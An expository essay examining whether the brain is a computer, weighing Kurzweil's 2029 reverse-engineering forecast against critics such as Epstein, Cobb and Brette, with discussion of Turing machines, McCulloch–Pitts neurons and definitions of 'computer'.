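# Is the brain a computer? The critics' arguments and what they mean for forecasts of reverse-engineering the brain

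## What the reverse-engineering forecasts claim about the brain

Most psychologists and neuroscientists who study thinking accept some version of the information-processing view, the idea that thinking and perceiving are forms of information processing, like a computer's work. According to this view, the brain takes in signals from the senses, transforms them, keeps some of the results and uses them to control the body. A minority of psychologists, neuroscientists and historians of neuroscience reject this view. The disagreement matters for several well-known forecasts about artificial intelligence, which assume that the brain has methods that researchers can find and engineers can rebuild in a machine.

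The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the best known of these forecasts. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him how long it would be before anyone could build a functioning artificial brain, Kurzweil answered, "I've consistently said 2029." Three years later, in *The empty brain*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, the American psychologist Robert Epstein wrote that people are not born with algorithms and never develop them. He named Kurzweil's 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* as a typical example of what he considered the mistaken belief that people have them. Epstein did not discuss the 2029 date, and the Kurzweil forecast he attacked directly was that people will one day download their minds into computers. But his argument also applies to the 2029 forecast, because if the brain has no algorithms, no one can extract them by any date.

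### Neurons, algorithms and Marr's levels

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in passing signals. A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, a figure that Epstein and Kurzweil both use. Each synapse has a strength, which sets how much an arriving signal affects the receiving neuron. When the combined effect is large enough, the neuron sends a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, along its output fibre to the next synapses. Learning changes the strengths of synapses, among other things. Everyone in the dispute accepts this description, but they disagree about whether this activity amounts to carrying out an algorithm.

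An algorithm is a finite list of elementary steps that turns an input into an output. A child can use the long division algorithm to get the right answer without knowing why the steps work. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing made the idea exact by describing an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The rules determine what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. Nobody has found an algorithm that a person can follow but a Turing machine cannot, and most mathematicians believe none exists.

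A function is computable if some algorithm can produce its values. Addition is computable, but Turing's work implies that some functions are not. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. So the claim that a brain's abilities are computable could turn out to be false.

A stored-program computer, such as a laptop or phone, is a physical machine that keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so a user can change what it does by loading new instructions without rewiring it. An algorithm does not need such a machine. The gears in an old mechanical adding machine add each column and carry the one, following a procedure built into their shape and arrangement rather than a stored list of instructions. Epstein uses "algorithm" more narrowly, to mean a set of rules that a computer stores inside itself along with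 its data, so in his sense the adding machine runs no algorithm. Part of the disagreement over whether the brain "contains" algorithms comes from this difference in usage.

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what it is made of. A cash register, his example, adds prices at the top level. At the middle level, it has a way of representing numbers and a procedure for adding them, and a procedure that suits Arabic numerals will not suit Roman ones. At the bottom level, it consists of gears or a chip. The levels constrain one another only loosely, since many procedures compute the same sum and many materials can carry out the same procedure. Kurzweil's forecast concerns the middle level. He predicts that researchers will find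 the procedure in brain tissue so that engineers can run it on chips. Epstein could accept much of what an observer says about a person's abilities and much of what an anatomist says about cells, but he denies that the brain has any representations or procedures to find at the middle level.

### Kurzweil's forecast and his reasons

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) rests on the idea that people can come to understand their own intelligence, "to access our own source code". He forecast that supercomputers would have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer by 2020. He considered software the harder part, as he had already said in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), where he compared reverse-engineering the brain to the Human Genome Project. In the 2005 book he called computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient".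 AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* highlights this passage in its step-by-step reconstruction of his argument.

For the software, he argued that the resolution of brain scanning and the quantity of data about the brain were both doubling every year. In an interview with Computerworld, also published by Computerwoche, he said that once researchers had measurements from a brain region, they could build a detailed mathematical model of it rather quickly. He said they already had impressive models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He concluded that researchers would understand every region in detail within two decades and that effective software models of human intelligence would exist by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges put questions by text to a machine and to people and cannot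 tell which is which.

Kurzweil argued that critics underestimate exponential growth because they assume progress is linear, and his main example was the genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics expected the rest to take a century. But if the yearly output doubles, the total after *n* years is 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 ten-thousandths, so the whole genome is finished in the fourteenth year. He drew a similar lesson from chip-making. The science writer Matt Ridley reported in a column on the 2012 book that engineers working at five microns once scoffed at the idea of reaching one, and had since reached 0.022.

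Engineers could calculate how much work remained on the genome and on circuits, because a genome has a known length and a circuit has a measurable width. Nobody knows what fraction of an understanding of the brain a given model represents. By Kurzweil's own figures, if the number of well-modelled regions had doubled every year, as the data did, two dozen would have become 384 after four doublings, and researchers would have finished by about 2010. Kurzweil allowed them twenty years, so he must have assumed that understanding grows much more slowly than data, and nobody can work out from the growth of the data how much more slowly. AI Impacts similarly found that Kurzweil's argument suggests software will develop fast in some sense, but that he never measures its progress in years or compares it with the progress of hardware.

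By 2012 Kurzweil had a theory that made reverse-engineering the brain look simpler. He told O'Keefe that most neuroscientists believe different regions of the brain run different algorithms. He held that the neocortex, the outer sheet that makes up about 80 per cent of the human brain, "all runs the same algorithm". On his account, it consists of some 300 million modules of about 100 neurons each. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and a person's experience builds the modules into a hierarchy. If he is right, researchers need to find one algorithm, whereas his 2005 book had called for understanding several hundred regions. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, engineers could then emulate a whole neocortex without first translating its workings into an ordinary computer program. The review quotes Kurzweil's expectation that this would happen in 2029 and "become routine in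 the 2030s".

In 2024 Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, kept the date, which he had first given in 1999, but in his chapter on intelligence he leaned on a different kind of evidence. There he describes deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex. An artificial neuron in the simplest version multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, which stands in for the strength of a synapse, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold *θ*:

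output = 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > *θ*, and 0 otherwise.

Training means running the network on examples and adjusting the weights after each trial to improve its answers. Kurzweil acknowledges that little of this method came from examining brains. Researchers devised it before they understood in detail how biological networks are organised, and he counts it as an advantage that it solves problems people do not understand. Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of such networks, told him in 1964 that adding layers would overcome their weaknesses. Computers were not powerful enough to do this for decades, but the price of computing power fell by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the software to come from scanning brains, but in this chapter most of it comes from training.

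Kurzweil gave the newest version of the forecast at a conference in San Francisco on 7 April 2026. According to 이 (2026), in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, a report in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, he granted that artificial general intelligence is vaguely defined but said it will certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest. As evidence, he said that he had asked Google's Gemini model about a book he had not yet published and that its answer showed an understanding of his plan for the book. He expects that by the early 2030s people will struggle to tell whether a thought came from their own brain or from a machine.

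Kurzweil has kept the year 2029 but changed what he forecasts for it, which has variously been a functioning artificial brain, a machine that passes the Turing test and artificial general intelligence. An artificial brain has to resemble a brain in some way, but a machine can pass a conversational test without doing so, and evidence about how neurons work bears much less directly on that forecast.

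### Four premises

Stated in full, the forecast that engineers will reverse-engineer the brain by a given date needs four premises.

1. Procedure: the brain's abilities come from procedures that someone could state.
2. Separability: those procedures would produce the same abilities in another material.
3. Discoverability: researchers can find the procedures by examining brains.
4. Schedule: the growth of tools and data fixes a date by which they will have found them.

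The separability and discoverability claims both assume the procedure claim, and the schedule claim assumes discoverability. Anyone who rejects the procedure claim, as Epstein does, therefore need not argue against the others. It is also possible to accept the procedure claim and reject any of the others, as some scientists have.

Kurzweil claims that the neocortex runs a single algorithm, and he assumes that this algorithm can be separated from neurons. He told O'Keefe that a person with a hard search to do might borrow a billion extra pattern recognisers from the cloud for a few seconds, which makes sense only if a recogniser on a chip does the same job as one made of neurons. Epstein disagrees. He holds that even if a computer simulated the state of all 86 billion neurons, the result would mean nothing outside the body of the brain that produced it.

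Kurzweil quotes the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, who mused that human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's surely is. Kurzweil replies that researchers have already modelled neurons and substantial regions of the brain. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks no part of the brain can be understood. But Hofstadter's doubt was about the whole brain, and the reply leaves open whether models of parts will add up to an account of how a person reasons or speaks.

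Of the four claims, the schedule is the easiest to reject without taking a side on whether the brain is a computer. Epstein once asked Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the chemistry of learning in a sea snail, how long it would take to understand human memory. Kandel said a hundred years. He accepted that we would eventually understand it, but decades later than any date in Kurzweil's books.

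Each of the later sections tests one or more of these premises.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the argument over whether the brain is a computer goes wrong because people treat three claims as one: that the brain is a computer, that it computes, and that a computer could do what it does. Any one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Something can compute without being a computer in the everyday sense. A clerk doing long division on paper computes, but hardly anyone today would call the clerk a computer. A computer can also reproduce the behaviour of something that does not compute. Astronomers use computers to predict where Mars will be next year, but nobody supposes that Mars computes its own position. A machine can also match a human ability without following the human procedure. Kurzweil recalls that Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and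 lost to a computer five years later. The winning machine examined millions of positions a second, which no human player does, and psychologists learned little from its victory about how Kasparov chose his moves.

The reverse-engineering forecast assumes that the brain computes, in the sense that it carries out procedures, and that those procedures could also run on a different material. It doesn't require the brain to resemble a laptop, and Kurzweil never said that it does. His 2005 book lists differences between brains and computers, among them that the brain's circuits are slow, work in massive parallel, mix analog and digital processes and rewire themselves. If the machine comes from training, the forecast of artificial general intelligence by 2029 requires only that a computer could do what the brain does, and perhaps only the part that shows in behaviour.

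Epstein's essay argues in the opposite direction. He describes how a computer stores the word "dog" as three bytes and moves such patterns from place to place, finds nothing similar in people, and concludes that people have no algorithms. That follows only if anything that carries out an algorithm must store symbols and rules as a laptop does. The adding machine is a counterexample, because it carries out an algorithm using gears, with no stored instructions.

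## The argument that the computer is the latest in a line of discarded comparisons

Epstein also argues from history. He says that people have explained the mind for two thousand years by comparing it with technology, and that the earlier comparisons now look silly. He expects the comparison with the computer to look silly too. Matthew Cobb, a biologist and historian of science at the University of Manchester, tells a similar story in his 2020 book *The Idea of the Brain*, but draws a milder conclusion.

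### Two versions of the history

Epstein takes his list from *In Our Own Image* (2015), in which the artificial intelligence expert George Zarkadakis describes six metaphors. In the oldest, a god forms people out of clay and gives them a spirit. For more than 1,600 years after the invention of hydraulic engineering in the third century BCE, people explained body and mind by the flow of fluids called humours. By the 1500s craftsmen were building automata with springs and gears, which eventually inspired René Descartes to call humans complex machines. People based new theories on electricity and chemistry in the 1700s, then compared the brain to the telegraph in the mid-1800s and to the computer in the 1940s.

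Cobb gives a shorter list in an essay on the website of the German testing company TÜV SÜD. He starts with the hydraulic and clockwork machines of the seventeenth century and moves on to the telegraph and the telephone exchange. Since the 1950s, he writes, concepts from computing have dominated: feedback loops, information, codes and computation.

Written out, the argument is an induction:

1. Each age compared the brain with the most advanced machine it had.
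2. Scientists later gave up each of those comparisons.
3. The comparison with the computer is one more of the same kind.

Therefore scientists will probably give it up too.

Epstein drops the "probably" and writes that the metaphor "will certainly be cast aside". Five earlier cases cannot support certainty. Philosophers of science call the same argument, applied to scientific theories in general, the pessimistic induction. Its strength depends on how alike the cases are and why the earlier ones failed.

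### Steno, Helmholtz and von Neumann

Three people who appear in these histories wrote something more careful than the histories suggest.

Cobb opens with Nicolaus Steno, a Danish anatomist who argued in 1665 that to understand the brain we must treat it as a machine and take it apart. Steno gave his lecture in a Paris salon, and Andrault (2018) describes it as mainly a review of anatomists' errors about the brain's structure. Descartes was among those he criticized. In a passage reproduced in *Nicolas Stensen’ Discourse on The Anatomy of the Brain*, Steno admires the contrivance of Descartes's machine but calls it "a fruitless attempt" to show that real men are made like it. Steno took from machines the method of opening the thing up and looking, which neuroscientists still follow. Readers in the 1660s already understood the comparison in two ways, and Andrault (2016) argues that this led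 them to make contradictory claims about the role of anatomy.

Epstein writes that the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz compared the brain to a telegraph. But in the 1863 passage that appears in Cobb's *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (2021), Helmholtz compared nerves with telegraph wires. The same wire can ring a bell, explode a mine or move a magnet, depending on the apparatus at its end. Helmholtz argued that nerves, too, all carry one kind of signal, and that sensations differ because the brain interprets the signals differently. Epstein is right, though, that the comparison was made in this period. The inventor Alfred Smee wrote in 1850 that animals really have "electro-telegraphic communication" in their nerves, and according to *Machine, organism and language*, Helmholtz and his colleague Emil du Bois-Reymond did take the telegraph as a model for the nervous system. Others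 reversed the comparison. According to *The Telegraphic Body*, the explorer Alexander von Humboldt saw telegraph cables as the nerves of a society.

Epstein's last example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who he says "stated flatly" that the nervous system is "prima facie digital". The phrase comes from von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). "Prima facie" means "at first sight". Von Neumann explains a few pages later that a neuron looks digital because it either sends a pulse or does not, like a 1 or a 0, but that this description is simplified. With the complications included, he writes, the digital character "no longer stands out quite so clearly and unequivocally". Later in the book he describes the nervous system's notation as "not digital but statistical".

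Von Neumann's reasoning shows how scientists can learn from a comparison by finding where it fails. Nerves signal the strength of a stimulus by the rate of their pulses, usually between 50 and 200 a second. Counting pulses for one second distinguishes only about 150 levels, or a little over two decimal digits. He allowed two or three digits, but thought a computer doing equally complicated work would need ten or twelve, because long calculations amplify early errors. Pulse rates do tolerate errors better, since losing one pulse barely changes a rate, while losing one digit can make a number meaningless. He still called the nervous system a computing machine, but he knew of no other that could work reliably at such low precision.

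### Whether each age used its newest machine and then dropped it

The first step of the induction doesn't fit the dates, because a comparison that lasted 1,600 years cannot have been with the newest machine for most of that time. In the computer's case, a theory of the brain also helped to shape the machine. In 1943 the American researchers Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model that treated each neuron as a logic device, either on or off. According to Cobb, their logical concepts inspired von Neumann's work on computers, and von Neumann set out his design for a stored-program machine in 1945.

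The second step is partly right. In the 1630s Descartes suggested that a fluid moves the body, as water moved the statues he had seen in Parisian parks. When anatomists cut nerves open, they found no such fluid. The comparison was wrong, and little of it survives except some vocabulary.

The telegraph was a better comparison. In 1894 the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal described the neuron as having one part that receives currents, one that transmits them and one that distributes them, which is still roughly how textbooks introduce it. But he objected to the telegraph as a model of the whole brain because a telegraph network is a fixed grid, while mental exercise can change the brain. Two years earlier, *Talks with Dr. Mandeville*, printed in a popular health magazine, had raised a different objection. A telegraph office delivers the message it was given, but when a burned hand sends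 a message up the spinal cord, the response is a jump. The telephone exchange, which the French philosopher Henri Bergson preferred, met Cajal's objection in part because it can route calls flexibly. But it lacks even simple feedback loops, so later writers often favoured richer comparisons.

The wiring diagram, which grew out of both technologies, is still in use. The Harvard psychologist Leonard Troland called for a wiring diagram of human vision in 1922, and Eric Kandel used the term in 1970 for his work on the sea snail. Cobb sees no sign of it going out of fashion. He thinks it does little harm because every biologist knows that neurons are not wires.

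Some comparisons between organs and machines have lasted for centuries. By the 1630s scholars understood that the heart is a pump, and that comparison has survived because it correctly describes what the heart does. Anyone who uses history to predict the end of the computer comparison has to explain why it is more like the discarded idea of fluid in the nerves than like the pump. That requires evidence about brains, which the list of old metaphors doesn't provide.

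### Computation as a machine and as an abstract notion

The third step is to treat the computer as one more machine, like a clock or a telegraph. A laptop is such a machine, but computation is a more general idea that predates the electronic computer. The Institute for Advanced Study's *An Artificially Created Universe* describes the computer that von Neumann's team began designing in Princeton in late 1945 as the physical realisation of Turing's theoretical universal machine of 1936.

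Von Neumann explains why the notion of computation is so general, using Turing's result that instructions can make one computing machine behave as if it were another. The first machine examines each order meant for the second, works out what the second would have done, and does that. Two machines with quite different parts can therefore carry out the same computations, and the word "computation" refers to what they have in common. No similar result holds for clocks or telegraphs, since a clock cannot be set to work as a telegraph. Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016), a reply to Epstein, makes a related point about information, which genomes and immune systems also seem to process.

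A critic can answer that the abstract notion of computing also came from a machine, since *Machine, organism and language* traces Turing's device to the telegraph, but an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. The French neuroscientist Romain Brette has a better objection. His *Brains beyond computers* (2026) observes that computation, code, control and optimisation are all engineering concepts, and that a machine is an artifact somebody made for a purpose. Cobb similarly writes that brains evolved over more than five hundred million years without a designer, so there is little reason to expect them to work like machines that people build. A more abstract notion of computing does not avoid this objection. But the lack of a designer cannot be a flaw in every comparison with a machine, because nobody designed the heart and it still works as a pump.

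### How far Cobb and Epstein differ

Cobb denies that the brain is a computer, but says it is "more like a computer than it is like a clock". He thinks each comparison helped scientists carry out new experiments and reinterpret old findings. But he worries that people who hold tightly to a comparison limit what they can think. The computer metaphor encourages them to imagine a device that passively responds to inputs, and to forget that the brain is an active organ in a body. He concludes that the metaphor "may be reaching its limits". He does not know what will replace it, and he allows that progress in artificial intelligence might give it "a new lease of life".

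Epstein writes that in half a century the metaphor has produced "few, if any, insights". He reports that he challenged researchers at a prestigious institute to account for intelligent behaviour without it, and that months later they still could not. He takes this to show how sticky the metaphor is, but one would also expect it if the metaphor were useful. He also blames a bad syllogism: computers behave intelligently, computers process information, therefore everything intelligent processes information. That is a fallacy, but von Neumann did not reason that way; he started from how a nerve impulse behaves.

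Research on vision is a counterexample to "few, if any". Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes a model that the mathematician Oliver Selfridge proposed in the late 1950s. In the model, one layer of units detects simple features of a letter, such as a stroke, and passes its results to a layer that detects larger patterns. Soon afterwards, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details. They may not have needed Selfridge's model, but it described the kind of arrangement they found.

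In the same article, Cobb called the McCulloch and Pitts framework "complete rubbish" and said that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". In 2021 he had called their suggestion "influential but mistaken". Their model neuron is close to the threshold unit described earlier. If it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are on, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires when at least one is on, which is OR. McCulloch and Pitts argued that networks of such neurons could perform simple calculations.

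Cobb's counterexample is a neuron in a maggot that responds when the body stretches too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires more the more the maggot stretches, so it signals an amount, whereas the 1943 model allows only yes or no. This is good evidence against that model, but not against computation in general. Cobb says the neuron contains a frequency code, and von Neumann made the same observation about firing rates in a book where he called the nervous system a computing machine.

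### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, then a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, began his newspaper article *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (2015) with the same kind of list. He notes that Descartes compared the brain to a hydraulic pump, Freud to a steam engine and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram to a holographic storage device. He grants that science has a poor record here, but does not conclude that the computer belongs on the list. He thinks the critics have only the serial, stored-program computer in mind, and that their standard arguments are weak.

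One of those arguments is that brains work in parallel while computers do one thing at a time. Marcus replies that desktop computers have always done some things in parallel and that newer chips do far more. Another is that brains are analog, varying smoothly, while computers are digital. He answers that most early computers were analog, and that nobody yet knows whether the brain is analog, digital or a mixture. A third is that computers have no emotions. He replies that the amygdala, a brain region that modulates emotion, seems to work much like the rest of the brain. It turns inputs into outputs, which is "pretty much what computers do". This answer is weaker than the other two, because organs that aren't computers, such as the liver, also turn inputs into outputs.

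Marcus never explains why the past failures should count for so little. In effect, he sets aside the inference from those failures and examines the objections directly, which is a better way to find out whether the comparison holds.

He also suggests a kind of computer that the brain might resemble. With Adam Marblestone of MIT and Thomas Dean of Google, he had proposed in the journal *Science* that researchers start from the field programmable gate array, a chip with many logic blocks that engineers can reconfigure individually. One block might do arithmetic while another processes a signal and a third looks something up in a table, and the chip's computation depends on how the blocks are set. The brain might similarly combine a set of basic operations, such as building sequences, retrieving information from memory and routing it between regions. Researchers would then have to explain how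 neurons carry out these operations and how the operations produce behaviour. Marcus does not think the brain literally is such a chip. His choice fits the old pattern of comparing the brain to advanced machinery, but it is specific enough for researchers to test.

### What the induction could show about forecasts

If the induction is right and neuroscientists one day stop describing the brain in terms of computation, this would most affect the discoverability and schedule premises. Kurzweil's 2029 date assumes that researchers already know what kind of thing they are looking for. If the basic concepts may change, the remaining work is even harder to estimate. Cobb thinks researchers first need a theory of small networks of neurons, and expects that applying it to the human brain will be "the work of centuries".

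The induction has much less bearing on whether engineers can rebuild the brain's abilities. In his 2012 foreword to von Neumann's book, Kurzweil explains that the claim that brains and machines are equivalent rests on the idea that the brain obeys natural law, so its information processing cannot exceed that of a Turing machine. That claim may be false, but the abandonment of the telegraph comparison is no evidence against it. Marcus notes that aeroplanes may not fly like birds but are subject to the same forces of lift and drag. Engineers can even start from a mistaken description of the brain. McCulloch and Pitts were wrong about how neurons connect, but their model still laid the groundwork for many of the neural networks behind today's most powerful AI systems.

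## Whether the brain is a computer under each meaning of the word

Marcus suspected that critics of the comparison had only the serial, stored-program computer in mind. In February 2022 Blake Richards, of the Mila research institute in Montreal, and Timothy Lillicrap, of the AI company DeepMind, based a paper on a similar point. They argued that both sides are right because each means something different by "computer". The brain is literally a computer as computer scientists use the word, but obviously isn't one as most other people use it. They concluded that the dispute was about the meaning of a word and proposed dropping it.

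Brette replied in *Brains as Computers* (2022) that Richards and Lillicrap misunderstand what computer scientists mean by "computer", and that under the correct meaning the brain is not one. He returned to the argument in a book, *The Brain, In Theory* (2026).

### What Richards and Lillicrap mean by a computer

Richards and Lillicrap follow the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a word's meaning is mostly its use, so they look at how people use "computer". They begin with algorithms. In the 1930s the American mathematician Alonzo Church defined algorithms exactly with a formal system called the lambda calculus, and his definition turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. The Church–Turing thesis is the belief that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm.

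This suggests defining a computer as any physical machinery that carries out an algorithm to compute a function. But that definition is too broad, because it would make nearly everything a computer. For example, a ball thrown upwards at speed *v* reaches the height *vt* − ½*gt*² after *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. That function is computable, and someone could find its values by throwing the ball and measuring its height, so the ball would be a computer.

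Computer scientists speak literally of quantum computers and DNA computers, which work nothing like a laptop. Leonard Adleman, who used DNA to solve a mathematical problem in 1994, imagined that a single large molecule and some enzymes might one day make a "general purpose computer". Richards and Lillicrap conclude that computer scientists reserve the word for a universal machine, meaning physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function, leaving aside limits of memory, time, noise and energy. A laptop therefore counts, even though it would run out of memory on many computable functions, but a thrown ball doesn't, because it computes only the functions that describe its own flight.

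They give three reasons for thinking that brains meet this definition:

1. Brains are physical. Richards and Lillicrap know of no brain scientist who doubts it.
2. A person with pencil and paper can in theory carry out any program that a digital computer can.
3. Real neural circuits can probably do whatever artificial neural networks can do, and mathematicians have shown that artificial networks can compute any computable function.

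The definition doesn't require a brain to work like a Turing machine, since a laptop doesn't work like one either. It also doesn't depend on the fact that computers can simulate neurons.

The other meaning is based on desktop computers. Richards and Lillicrap say that by "computer", academics outside computer science usually mean a human-made device that takes in inputs, runs a program one step at a time and handles discrete symbols. Brains do most things in parallel, spread their representations over many cells, and control a body whose movements change what the senses pick up next. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek made that last point against the computer comparison in 1999. Richards and Lillicrap reply that engineers routinely use computers to control things, so his objection applies only to the desktop meaning. They accept that this meaning fits a small part of human thought, such as long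 division or sorting a list.

### Brette's reply

*Brains as Computers* defines a computer as a programmable machine, one whose user gives it explicit instructions that fully specify in advance what it will do. Brette says that ordinary speakers and computer scientists both use the word this way. Computer science has no official definition of a computer, but he notes that its definitions of other terms, such as "computable function", rely on the notion of a program.

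He argues that Richards and Lillicrap's words "can in theory" obscure the need for a programmer. For any computable function, somebody could wire an enormous pile of electronic components, such as transistors, into a circuit that computes it, so the pile "can in theory" compute anything computable. Yet nobody calls a pile of transistors a computer. To make it one, an engineer would have to add machinery that builds the right circuit from a user's instructions. Without that requirement, any large enough group of atoms would be a computer too.

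Brette is right that "it can compute any function" is ambiguous. It might mean that for every function, some arrangement of the parts computes it, or that a single arrangement computes every function when given suitable instructions. A laptop meets the second, stricter condition, while a pile of transistors meets only the first.

The same ambiguity affects a founding result of computational neuroscience. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of their on-off neurons can compute any logical function, meaning any rule that turns a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no. The proof uses one unit for each input pattern that should give a yes. Each unit fires only for its own pattern, and all of them feed into an OR unit, which fires if any of them does.

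Suppose the network should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Unit A has weights 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5, so it fires only when the first input is on and the second is off. Unit B has weights −1 and 1 and the same threshold, so it fires only when the second input is on and the first is off. The output unit has weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, so it fires if A or B does. Changing A's weights to 1 and 1, raising its threshold to 1.5, and setting B's weights to 0 makes the same three units compute AND. With suitable settings, they can compute any of the 16 logical functions of two inputs.

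But in the model, the weights are parameters that the modeller chooses and holds fixed while the activity of the units varies. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, published in the online magazine The Transmitter, Brette points out that brains have no such division between parameters and variables. The strength of a synapse changes through the brain's own processes, so it is another variable, not a setting that a user picks.

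This is why he thinks the brain could literally be a computer only under dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield held that view, and in *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) he called the brain a computer and said that the mind programs it. Most neuroscientists reject dualism, so if they want to call the brain a computer literally, they have to find another programmer.

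The brain might program itself by learning. Brette answers that a cat cannot program itself to play chess, because the biological processes that change its synapses don't let it adopt just any set of instructions. Perhaps a surgeon with impossible skill could rewire a cat to play, but then the surgeon would be the programmer. He adds that living cells continually rebuild themselves, not only their synapses, so there is no fixed hardware to run the supposed software.

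Evolution is the other candidate for the brain's programmer. The genome specifies proteins and constrains how the brain develops, but it does not list the strengths of synapses. A mutation might therefore make the whole brain larger, but it would not connect two particular neurons. Brette also says that a programmer writes instructions to reach a goal, whereas natural selection acts on random changes, so calling evolution a programmer implies a belief in intelligent design.

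That last step goes too far. Engineers sometimes produce programs by randomly changing existing ones and keeping the versions that work best, and the results are still programs. A machine is programmable if someone can replace its program, however the first one came about. The cat is the better argument, because nobody, including the cat, can load a new program into a cat.

Richards and Lillicrap cite two theorems to support their point about neural networks, and how badly this damages the point depends on which one they rely on. In 1991 the mathematician Kurt Hornik proved that networks without loops can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes over a limited range of inputs. But each function needs its own weights, and some need a bigger network, so this is a result about rearranging parts, and the pile of transistors is a fair objection to it.

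In 1995 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved the stronger result that one network with loops and fixed weights can do the work of a universal Turing machine, with the program supplied as part of the input. Because the weights never change, the objection about the pile of transistors doesn't apply to this theorem. However, the proof lets the activity of a single unit carry an unlimited number of digits, and the network stores the whole tape in them. Von Neumann put the precision of a nerve signal at two or three digits. More neurons could make up some of the difference, just as more memory chips do in a laptop. The larger gap is that nobody has shown that a cat's brain is one of the networks that are universal.

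### The person with pencil and paper

The pencil-and-paper argument avoids these difficulties because it is obvious who the user is. Someone who has never heard of a greatest common divisor can find one by following instructions. She writes down two numbers, divides the larger by the smaller, and writes down the remainder. Then she crosses out the larger number and repeats with the two that are left. When the remainder is 0, the number she last divided by is the answer. If she starts with 252 and 105, the first remainder is 42. Dividing 105 by 42 leaves 21, and dividing 42 by 21 leaves 0, so the answer is 21.

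A person given written instructions for sorting names can sort names. Given the rule table of a universal Turing machine and enough paper, the same person could compute anything computable. That makes the person a programmable machine by Brette's definition, or at least a programmable thing, which he says is enough.

In 2022 he accepted this, writing that an educated person, though not a brain, a cat or a young child, might "literally and trivially" be a computer. In the 2026 excerpt he writes instead that neither a brain nor a person can be one, because neither is programmable. The earlier position is better, because "computer" was the name of a person's job before there were electronic machines. The people who did that job could refuse or get bored, so a person can be a computer even if instructions never fully specify what she does. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a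 Computer* (Maley, 2022) recounts that scientists and engineers employed people, most often women, to do their calculations, and that Turing modelled his imaginary machine on their work.

Brette has a better defence: the argument proves something about a person with paper, not about a brain. In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 235 Romain Brette* (2026), he explains that writing on paper matters because an algorithm returns later to its intermediate results, so they must not change in the meantime. A mark on paper stays the same until someone alters it.

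Engineers had to work hard to get the same stability from a machine. Early computers used gears. Electronic ones use the flip-flop, a circuit that joins two transistors so that it settles into one of two states and stays there. A clock ensures that circuits exchange results only after they have settled. Brette says that neurons lack this stability because their voltage fluctuates constantly and they affect one another with no pause for anything to settle. On his account, a brain can do long division without containing any stable symbols, as long as it has a hand and a pen to write them on a page.

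Richards and Lillicrap say that even without paper, a person is limited only by memory, time and energy. To multiply 17 by 6 in their heads, many people work out 60 and 42, hold on to both and add them to get 102. So a brain can keep a few results steady for a few seconds, and Brette himself allows that stable states can arise in a system that constantly fluctuates. Mental and written arithmetic then seem to differ in the amount of memory available. Richards and Lillicrap ignore limits on memory when they call a laptop universal, and it seems fair to ignore them here too. An educated adult is then about as universal a machine as a laptop.

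However, cats and two-year-olds fail this test. If someone becomes a universal machine by learning to follow written rules, that cannot explain how she sees, walks or recognises her mother, because she could do these things before she went to school. Brette said on the Brain Inspired podcast that he finds it odd to suppose that all other thinking consists of step-by-step reasoning, since people spend years learning to reason that way and many never do it well.

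### The objection that everything is a computer

Philosophers were arguing about cases like the thrown ball long before 2022. The mathematical theory of computation cannot settle them, because it concerns computation in the abstract, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains. Maley compares it to number theory, which you can use to work out whether the number of clouds in a photograph is prime, but only after you have decided what counts as one cloud.

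The most extreme argument came from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. According to Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, an early word processor. If they were right, a rock would be running whatever program a brain runs, and calling the brain a computer would tell us nothing.

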